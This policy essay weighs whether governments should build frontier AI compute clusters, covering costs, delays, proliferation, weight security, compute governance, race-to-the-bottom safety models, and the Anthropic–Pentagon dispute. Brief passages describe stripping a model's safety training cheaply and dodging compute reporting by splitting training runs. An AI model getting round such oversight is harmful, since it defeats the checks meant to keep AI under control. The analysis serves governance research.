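China has had nearly the opposite problem to Europe's. In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* that developers had announced more than 500 data-centre projects across China in 2023 and 2024, many with local government backing. She cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Some investors had little experience of AI. Others had built centres for model training in remote places with cheap electricity, but demand then moved towards inference, for which companies prefer data centres close to their users.

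The 80% figure is secondhand and may no longer hold, because demand for inference has grown a lot since early 2025. Private investors also owned or funded many of the centres, so the state was only partly at fault. Still, the case suggests that speed alone is a poor goal. Local officials had good reason to announce and open data centres, because construction counts as economic growth, but much less reason to ask who would use them. A government that aimed for parity could create the same incentive nationally, because it would judge success by the number of chips installed.

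The EU's method partly guards against this. Bidders must show that they have potential customers, and public payments begin only when a site is ready to provide computing time. These requirements are one reason the programme is slow, since each consortium has to find customers, investors and matching public money before it can build.

### What better design could fix

Much of the gigafactories' delay comes from how the programme was designed. About two of the 3.3 years come before any construction contract. The EU spent that time creating a legal basis, dividing the cost among itself, national governments and companies, and organising the competition. It allows 18 months for building, which is close to the 16 months Colossus 2 took to go from cleared land to 946 megawatts, though Colossus 2 is a far larger site. A single country that already has a site, a power supply and a budget could avoid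 most of the first two years, as the UK did with Isambard-AI.

Some delay would remain, because legislators have to approve the money and public bodies usually have to take competing bids, which protects taxpayers from waste and corruption. If these steps took six months and construction took 18, a cluster ordered to match the industry's largest would be only 16% of the leader's size when it opened. The government could compensate, as the US laboratories did, by ordering a machine 6.25 times as large as today's leader. After two years of improvement in chips, this would cost about 3.3 times as much as Colossus 2, or roughly $150 billion. Most of that money would fail to serve its purpose if industry slowed down or the government's own builders fell behind.

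Unstable budgets are harder to prevent by design, because voters are entitled to elect a government with different priorities. Long contracts help. Once EuroHPC JU signs, it will pay an agreed price for computing time for five years, and a new government could not easily stop the payments. But the public would have to keep paying that price even if rental prices fell. A parity programme would also need to spend about 1.8 times as much each year as the year before. Few parliaments would promise that for a single machine, and a later parliament could reasonably refuse to continue.

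Late delivery is a much stronger argument against parity with industry than against public compute in general. A cluster meant to match industry's largest would have only 40% of the leader's capacity if it opened a year late, so it would miss its purpose. If a 10,000-chip machine for universities were equally late, researchers would lose a year of work, but the machine could still run nearly all the experiments they wanted it for.

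## Whether more frontier-capable actors make AI more dangerous

A government that overcame these obstacles would become one more organisation able to train the most capable models. Some people who work on AI safety oppose parity for that reason, and they make two separate arguments. The first is that proliferation, the spread of frontier systems or of the ability to train them, could give more actors dangerous abilities even if no developers were competing. The second is that developers racing to finish first could cut safety work, which could happen even if every model stayed under its developer's control.

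### How abilities could spread from a public cluster

A new public laboratory might fail to notice that a model it has trained can write cyberweapons or design pathogens. Keeping the model in-house would not remove the danger. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that without good security, a model used internally might more easily reach private code and data, including its own weights (its parameters).

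Outside researchers could misuse their allocations. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained on biological sequences with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, because such models might help someone design a weapon. A thousand H100s can do that many operations in about three days. Each of the 2,000 groups sharing a frontier cluster in the earlier example would have more than three times that amount. But a 10,000-chip university machine could also supply 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so this risk is a reason to vet users on every large public machine and has little bearing on parity with industry.

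A public project is especially likely to release its weights, as the Apertus team did, because openness is often part of its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded, and the developer cannot make users install a fix. Safety training gives little protection after release. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, after which the model answered most harmful requests.

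Thieves could steal weights the laboratory meant to keep. Even a trillion-parameter model fits on a single portable drive. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, and at the third a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached that level.

A newcomer's security matters more than its being one more target for theft. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 41% (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). A sixth developer with the same security raises it to 47%. If the sixth instead has a 30% chance of theft, the total rises to 59%, and if it has a 2% chance, the total rises only to 42%.

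Finally, staff could leave and take their knowledge with them. Better methods can cut the compute needed fiftyfold, so a few people who know them may be as useful to a hostile government as a large shipment of chips. A laboratory staffed like a university, with people leaving every few years, would spread this knowledge faster than one with permanent staff. Governments have few acceptable ways to prevent this spread, because people are free to change jobs and to talk. But companies lose staff too, and they employ far more people with frontier experience than a public laboratory would.

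### Why a few large clusters are easier to control

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, but anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example. Inspectors can also count chips and calculate their performance. Few companies supply the chips. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

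These properties let a government find the sites where someone could train a frontier model, require reports from them, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules. Belfield, who also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. He compares this with nuclear technology, where each export-controlled good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

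One public cluster in a country that already inspects its companies would hardly weaken this system. Inspectors would have eleven sites to watch instead of ten, and the government would own the eleventh. Agreement between countries is the greater difficulty. Sastry and colleagues note that international agreement on responsible use could become harder as more states acquire compute. If three governments have frontier clusters, three pairs of governments need to trust each other, but with ten governments the number of pairs rises to 45. Many countries pursuing parity would therefore do more damage than a single public cluster. Governments might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into a site that does defence work.

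Control through compute is weakening anyway, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that can cut communication between groups of chips by a factor of up to 500. With these methods, a company can spread one training run over several of its own sites, which the paper calls distributed training, or volunteers can pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator, which it calls decentralised training. Start-ups have already trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, although these models performed worse than others of their size. If nobody controls the whole network, a regulator has no single operator to order to stop the training.

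Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to lead, because these companies can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. A regulator that watches a few large clusters will therefore see the most capable models first, but over time will become less able to see models that match the frontier of a few years earlier.

### What one more site adds when open models are months behind

The harm from another frontier developer also depends on how soon people could get the same abilities elsewhere, and they would not have to wait long. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its general capability index. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, on 70 narrow hacking tasks, two Chinese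 open-weight models matched closed models released four and five months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

Other measurements give a longer lag. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software security research, found that open-weight models could discover and confirm software flaws within 10 to 14 months of the first system to do so, and treats these figures as upper limits. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The shortest estimates may therefore understate the lag. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that this Chinese model, which is due for open release, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

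On any of these estimates, a public model two or three years behind the frontier gives attackers nothing new, because better models are already free to download. The proliferation argument is therefore weak against Apertus or a 10,000-chip university machine. It does apply to a public laboratory that reaches the frontier and immediately publishes its model's weights, because attackers would then get frontier abilities perhaps 4 to 14 months sooner.

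People disagree about how much those months are worth. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is no longer possible to keep AI's offensive hacking abilities from malicious users. That may be true over a year or two, but software companies can repair many flaws in six months if they have the better model first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the lag between two release dates differs from both the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute and the time defenders need to put protection in place. A well-resourced intelligence agency may gain nothing from an early release that would help a small criminal gang a great deal. Anyone who claims that withholding a model gives defenders time should therefore say which attackers it delays and what defenders will do in the meantime.

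### Safeguards for users and weights

Sastry and colleagues discuss checking the identity of people who buy very large amounts of computing, as banks must do with their customers. The 2023 executive order would have applied such checks to foreign customers who bought enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size then cost at least $100 million, so ordinary users would not have noticed the checks.

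That threshold separates a frontier cluster from the medium-sized public machines that most scientists need. A 10,000-chip machine would have to run a single project for more than nine months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its managers would almost certainly notice. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 could reach it in two days, and a user with 5% of that cluster could reach it in about 40 days. A frontier cluster would therefore need much closer supervision, although its managers would have an advantage over a cloud company because researchers have to explain their projects when they apply.

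Belfield would require developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and, as risks grow, to submit a risk assessment or even obtain approval. Data centres would report how their chips were used. An auditor could check the reports by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared run. Independent testers would examine the finished model before release.

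None of this would reliably stop a determined user. A respected scientist can misdescribe a project, and the challenges show only whether a chip is busy. Kryś and colleagues warn that someone could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing one run among several providers, which might include several public machines. When volunteers trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the groups of chips exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so there was little traffic for a provider to notice. Checks on large users also miss small specialised models.

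Weights are easier to protect. RAND's strictest security levels are meant to keep out foreign intelligence services, and Belfield expects developers to need help from their own government's security agencies to reach them. But a machine protected to that standard would be difficult to share with hundreds of university users, many of them from abroad. The laboratory could keep its own models separate from the research machine, but it would then be running two facilities.

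Delaying release is an easier safeguard for models the laboratory intends to publish. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint public project could release a model's weights once more capable models exist. If a public laboratory waited a year, its model would usually be no better than the open-weight models already available. Most scientists would lose little by waiting. Until the release, people who want a public model because it matches the companies' best would have to use it through a controlled service and trust its operator.

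### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a danger that comes from competition, even if no one steals or publishes anything. In its mathematical model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

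A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The last variable, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies race with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both have a safety level of 60%, a company that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by one point. A win is worth 0.6 to it, so it gains 0.6 points. It also loses 0.5 points, because the risk of disaster rises by one point in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so the company lowers its safety level. If both were at 40%, the gain would be 0.4 points and the loss still 0.5, so it would add precautions.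 Both companies therefore settle at 50% safety, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster.

If a third team joins, each has only a one-in-three chance of winning. Cutting safety now costs a team 0.33 points, because it is less likely to be the one whose AI fails. All three settle at 33%, and the risk rises to 67%. In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities,

risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (*e* × *n*)

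or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for races in which each team knows only its own capability, and for races in which all capabilities are public. The table applies their formulas to a third team joining two others.

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% → 67% | 67% → 75% | 67% → 75% |
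| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% → 33% | 56% → 63% | 42% → 53% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 5% → 3% | 12% → 17% |

An extra team usually raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. It can lower the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

Information also tends to raise the danger, which is the paper's most surprising result. Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capabilities, including their own. When every capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a narrow lead drops most of its precautions. But in the table's second row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, the risk is lower when all capabilities are public than when each team knows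 only its own.

### Whether a public project fits the model

One important difference between a public laboratory and the teams in the model is that the laboratory might be well behind. In the model, when all capabilities are public, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so a laboratory known to be two years behind would not change the risk. A laboratory at parity might become one of the top two and narrow the gap. Like the argument about proliferation, this argument counts against matching the frontier but hardly at all against more modest public compute.

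A public laboratory might also care more about safety than about winning. Suppose one joins the two companies in the first example and never gives up any safety. By the same reasoning, the companies settle at about 48% safety, the laboratory wins about 4% of the time, and the risk of disaster stays at about 50%. That is far lower than the 67% risk with an ordinary third team, but the government would have paid for a frontier cluster without making anyone noticeably safer.

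Even a laboratory that wanted only to prevent a disaster would be tempted to cut corners. Lowering its safety from 100% to 99% would raise its chance of winning by about 0.23 percentage points, and each additional win would come at the expense of a company that was only 48% safe. That would prevent about 0.12 points of risk and add only 0.04. The laboratory could sincerely argue that it had to hurry to keep somebody worse from winning, and its rivals could make the same argument about it.

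The effect is worse if the government builds its cluster to beat another country. Rivalry between states could raise *e* for everyone, including companies that governments enlist. With three teams, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 doubles the risk from 33% to 67%. Sharing technology or merging teams would have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors, so in their model a public project that absorbed two companies would be safer than one that competed with them.

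The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real developers. The model also assumes a single finish line, whereas companies have released many models and repeatedly overtaken one another. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant objects that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work well at all, so precautions might not always slow a team down. That is probably true of everyday reliability, but less so of rare catastrophic failures that customers never see.

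The same discussion proposes adding a government regulator to the model. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 90%, the risk could not exceed 10%, however many teams there were. On this model, a government therefore has more reason to enforce safety rules than to worry about whether it should be the third team or the fourth. Enforcement is much harder when some teams are in other countries.

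### The state as a frontier developer

A government that owns a frontier cluster might misuse it, for example by training surveillance or weapons models that a private developer would refuse to supply. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense illustrates such a refusal.

The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The company thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

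On 24 February 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

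Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. She also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

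On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found ample support for the department's view of the risk. According to the majority, restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation. The majority held that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the secretary. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

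On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

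A government with its own frontier models would not have needed Anthropic's consent, which supporters of public compute can see as an advantage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology. On this view, voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A government that could build its own model would also have less reason to threaten companies that refuse.

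Critics can draw the opposite lesson. A private company's refusal delayed the government and made the disagreement public, so courts, journalists and Congress could examine it. In a state laboratory, the government could make the same request as a secret order to employees. But a company's refusal has limited practical value, because the department could turn to other suppliers that accepted its terms. Building a public laboratory would remove an important check only if most frontier companies were willing to refuse.

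### State power, private power and a coordinated slowdown

People who fear concentrated private power have equally good reasons. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Sastry and colleagues argue that corporate projects lose legitimacy once their decisions could affect humanity as a whole. Anthropic's executives had a defensible view of autonomous weapons, but nobody elected them to set military policy, and their successors may disagree with that view. A public laboratory could provide an alternative to these companies and give legislators independent advice.

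A state already has police, prisons and an army, so frontier AI would add to coercive powers that companies lack. The state can also regulate companies, but only its own courts, legislature and voters can restrain it. Public ownership is therefore safest where those checks are strong and the laboratory belongs to a science agency instead of a defence ministry. Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards for government control of compute, such as independent inspectors, protection for whistle-blowers, judicial review and regular public reports. A law setting up a public cluster could include all of these and list prohibited uses. But a later government could change the law, or classify the work that inspectors most need to see.

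Supporters of a public developer can also answer the argument about racing by saying that a public project could stop more easily than a company. If AI became too dangerous to develop at full speed, no company would want to stop alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a joint public project could halt whenever one of its members raised a serious safety concern. It would have no shareholders to satisfy, and if it had absorbed the other frontier projects, it would have no rivals to overtake it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a single team has no reason to give up any safety, so the risk falls to zero. But the model leaves out the danger that this team would hold more power than any company or government has now.

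A public laboratory that just joined the existing companies would have much less influence over the pace of development. It could stop its own work, but the companies would carry on unless a law or an agreement bound them too. To enforce either, the government would need chip records, inspections and the power to halt a training run, none of which requires owning a cluster. Sastry and colleagues consider a reserve that would buy most of the advanced chips and release them at a pace its managers judged safe, but warn that this would give the managers too much power.

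A government with a frontier cluster would at least have something to offer in negotiations. It could shut down its own machine first and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips were idle. That would be more persuasive than asking other countries to make all the sacrifices. The offer would convince them only if they believed the government had no second cluster and its companies had stopped too.

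## Ways to serve the same aims without parity

A government can support science, oversight and public-interest models without building a frontier cluster. It can own a smaller machine, rent a large one for a few months, claim hours on companies' machines, or pass a law that lets inspectors see what companies have built. It can also share the cost of a large machine with companies or other countries. These options differ in who controls the chips, which can matter as much as how many there are.

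### Four families of public compute

In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) divide public compute schemes into four families. For the Ada Lovelace Institute, they interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in places including Canada, India and the United States.

| Family | How it works | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct provision, general-purpose | Large machines, often at national laboratories, serve many kinds of science | US Department of Energy supercomputers, EuroHPC | Spreading money too thinly across kinds of computing |
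| Direct provision, AI-focused | Machines built around AI chips, with support for AI users | UK AI Research Resource, NAIRR | Entrenching monopolies, unless other policies shape the market |
| Decentralised | Public money supports a network of smaller sites, public or private | India's Open Cloud Compute, Chinese cities' data centres | Nobody has tried it with very large investments |
| Market-based | Public money helps users buy time from commercial providers | India's compute vouchers | Subsidising the companies that already dominate |

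A public cluster deliberately kept behind industry's largest belongs to the AI-focused family, while short rentals and vouchers are market-based. A reserved share of private clusters is closest to the decentralised family, because the state would assemble its capacity from many sites. A legal right to examine models provides no compute, so it falls outside the typology.

The four families overlap in practice. Davies and Vipra list the NAIRR as direct provision, although companies donate some of its pilot's capacity. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters, along with better software and training. Any of the four families could provide these.

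### A smaller machine, or a large one for a few months

A government could stay two years behind industry for about $53 billion over four years, roughly a sixth of the cost of parity. It would have a permanent machine whose hours it could divide among university scientists, inspectors who train test models, and teams like the one behind Apertus. It could instead fix the budget and let the lag grow, which would be easier to get through a parliament.

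A lagging cluster could not run an experiment at the largest current scale, but a government could use it for the preparatory experiments and rent chips for the final run. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 146,000 H100s for a hundred days and cost $1–1.5 billion. One such run a year would add only about a tenth to the cluster's cost.

The rental contract would have to guarantee one connected block of chips on fixed dates and keep the owner, who may be a competitor, from inspecting the public team's data and methods. When chips are scarce, a government would have to reserve a large block long in advance or outbid other customers.

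### A reserved share of private clusters

A law could require the owners of very large clusters to set aside part of their computing time for public research. One per cent of Colossus 2 would be about 14,750 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot. A team using that entire one per cent could train Apertus in about two weeks.

This would be a tax that companies pay in chip time. At the autumn 2026 rent of about $11 an hour for a Blackwell chip, SpaceXAI would forgo about $570 million a year in income and probably pass some of the loss on to its customers. A government could instead collect the same sum in money and spend it on whatever researchers need most.

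A reserved share has the advantage of growing with the private cluster. If the leading cluster grows 2.5-fold a year, a 1% share stays about five years behind it (ln 100 / ln 2.5), and a 10% share about two and a half. A government that owns its chips has to ask the legislature for more money every year to keep the lag constant.

Companies could weaken the obligation by offering their oldest chips, handing out time in short blocks, or building their next site in another country. Many would also object to having outside researchers on machines that hold secret models. Researchers could not easily combine 1% of one company's cluster with 1% of another's for a single training run.

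Governments have more bargaining power when a company wants something from them, such as a subsidy, a permit or land. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes plans to work with private developers on AI data centres and power plants on the department's land. A lease for such a site could reserve computing time for public research. EuroHPC already reserves half the capacity of its machines for researchers based in the EU, but those machines are public. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that when governments attach conditions to public compute, they most often require users to publish their results or adopt a particular licence. They rarely ask for a share of profits or ownership.

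### Credits and rights of inspection

Some governments subsidize commercial computing. Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut the price by 40–50% for AI start-ups and researchers. Companies can also give away credits for their own cloud or models. These credits cost taxpayers nothing and can reach researchers within days. They are a good way to study a closed model, which no public cluster can run without the company's permission. They are less useful for building new models, and papers that acknowledged credits were no more likely than other papers to extend an existing model.

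The announced value of a credit can also exceed what the company gives up. Because owning a Blackwell chip costs far less than renting one, a dollar of credit costs the company about 19 cents if the chip would otherwise sit idle. If a paying customer would have rented the chip, the company loses the full dollar in sales.

A legal right of access helps oversight more than credits or chips do. METR's work at Anthropic depended on the company's consent. A law could make access compulsory and let a court or regulator decide what stays secret. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an interface or to the source code. Companies that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

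Those powers belong to a regulator, so they do little for university researchers. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A similar right for AI could let approved scientists run analyses on a closed model while its parameters stayed on the company's machines. This arrangement, called structured access, would have no lag, because the law can cover a model before its release. It would also give scientists some of the unpublished results that a public frontier run might otherwise have to rediscover. But it would provide no compute for training new models, and a government could not easily enforce it against a company with no business in its territory.

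### The Genesis Mission

The largest American attempt to combine public and private compute is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department wants to join its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one system, and expects this to speed up work, especially on energy and national security.

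At a summit in July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy also named the first 278 projects it would fund. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes goals that include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid and designing weapons faster. The $5 billion therefore funds a broad research programme, and even if the government spent all of it on hardware, it would buy only about a tenth of Colossus 2.

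Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 companies had also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. Nvidia pledged $1 billion over five years, AMD pledged $500 million and OpenAI pledged $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. If the whole $2.4 billion paid for chip time over five years at late-2026 prices, it would supply about 12,000 H100s continuously, more than twice the capacity of the NAIRR pilot. The real amount will be smaller, because part of the total is software and access to models.

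The mission's supercomputers rely on the same mixture of public and private resources.

| Machine | Site | Who provides what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Companies supply the machine and capital, and the department hosts it | Running since November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Same as Lux | Due to start operating in 2029 |
| Equinox (10,000 Blackwell chips) | Argonne | "Shared investments" by government and industry | Planned |
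| Solstice (100,000 Blackwell chips) | Argonne | "Shared investments" by government and industry | Planned |

The US Department of Energy and its partner companies share the computing power of Lux and Discovery, supercomputers that use AMD chips, according to a department official in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The partners announced Lux in October 2025, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes it as the first Genesis machine to go live. Lux took about 13 months, less time than Isambard-AI or JUPITER.

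### Who pays for Solstice

The Department of Energy, Argonne National Laboratory, Nvidia and Oracle announced the Solstice and Equinox supercomputers in the same month as Lux. Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* says government and industry will share the investment and the computing power, but does not specify who will own the machines or how computing time will be divided. Equinox was due in 2026, yet Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as "in the planning stages". Oracle agreed to give the department's researchers access to existing AI chips in the meantime.

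In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how to build, finance and run a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre would have computing power on the scale of 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia had signed on as its anchor partner. The site, size and main supplier all match Solstice, so this is probably the same project or its successor.

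Argonne wants private investors to pay for most of it. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) puts the private investment needed at $6 billion or more in the first 18 months. The figure is plausible for a first phase, since 100,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2's price per chip would cost about $8 billion. Argonne also asked for ideas on governance, user access and how to allocate time, so nine months after the announcement it was still working out who would control the machine and how much of it the public would get.

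University computing centres worry that most academics will be left out. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 research computing organisations, replied to Argonne in August. It asked for an affordable tier for academic researchers and students, including those outside the leading research universities, and for arrangements that let small institutions reserve time together. It also wants simple accounts, training and support staff from the start, so that researchers do not get stuck while signing up.

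### Parity, subsidy or dependence

Solstice would be much smaller than industry's largest clusters. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, it would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 17% of Colossus 2. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI alone was approaching 1.44 million GPUs. If Argonne's partners began building Solstice in January 2027 and finished in 18 months, industry's largest site might by then have the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, and Solstice would have 4% of that. Newer chips would raise that percentage, but sharing the machine with companies would reduce the public's portion.

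The government and the companies subsidise each other. The companies provide chips, credits and capital, while the government provides land, scientific data, users and research money. The government has also ordered faster permits for data centres. Some of the research money goes to companies. Large teams that applied to a $293 million Genesis funding programme had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 awards. The mission may also draw money away from other science, though Darío Gil, who leads it, disputes reports that his office has diverted research funds to it.

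Dependence is the more serious concern. Companies contribute in the hope of future revenue, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). Nvidia's $1 billion will embed its hardware and software in the national laboratories, according to *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026). After five years of free tools, a laboratory that wanted to switch suppliers would have to rewrite its software and retrain its staff. Private finance also makes the plan depend on the market. After the fall in AI shares, investors may be less willing than they were in July to put $6 billion into Argonne.

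The department has some protection because it buys from rival suppliers, with AMD chips at Oak Ridge and Nvidia chips at Argonne. National laboratories have also depended for decades on companies to build their supercomputers. But in earlier deals the government usually paid for the machine and decided who used it. If investors pay for Solstice, they will expect a say in how its computing time is allocated and what it is used for.

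How much machine time Argonne gives up depends on the contract. Even if rents fell to half their autumn 2026 level, investors could cover the cost of owning the chips by selling two-fifths of the hours, so Argonne can reasonably ask for at least half. That would give researchers the equivalent of 125,000 H100s, slightly more than the top of the range academic science can justify. If they got only a tenth of the hours, equivalent to 25,000 H100s, Solstice would mainly be a private data centre on public land.

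### One facility for several countries

The usual model for sharing a very expensive scientific machine is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Belfield explains that accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European governments paid for them together. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to fund compute the same way.

If ten countries split the cost equally, holding parity for four years would cost each about $7.5 billion a year, and staying two years behind would cost each about $1.3 billion a year. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. At the costs estimated earlier, €100 billion would pay for a shared cluster that stays two years behind industry for about five years, excluding electricity and staff.

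Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model for frontier AI in one important respect. Rival states can work together at CERN because its physics has little military use, but frontier AI has obvious military uses. He considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Countries joined that programme at one of three tiers, and those that paid more received more of the technology and could get their aircraft sooner.

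Members would probably include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and European allies such as the Netherlands and France. Governments would borrow much of their share, and companies and large investors would contribute the rest of the funding. Because other buyers would already have ordered the current chips, the partnership would commit to buying the next generation. Allies would also bring scarce resources, including chip-making equipment, skilled researchers, and cheap electricity. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the other members, who could object or leave.

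The cluster would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Staff might have to undergo intrusive background checks, get permission to travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield acknowledges that such rules would make recruitment harder and research slower. They would also exclude most of the academics a CERN for AI is supposed to serve. An open laboratory could admit them but could not safely hold the most dangerous models, so a shared facility would probably have to choose between openness and security, or pay for two separate machines.

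The partnership could run the finished model centrally and answer queries from people in member countries, which would keep the parameters in one place. Or it could send the parameters to licensed companies and public agencies in each country, which could adapt the model to local needs under supervision. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to monitored power stations. He leaves open what countries outside the partnership would receive.

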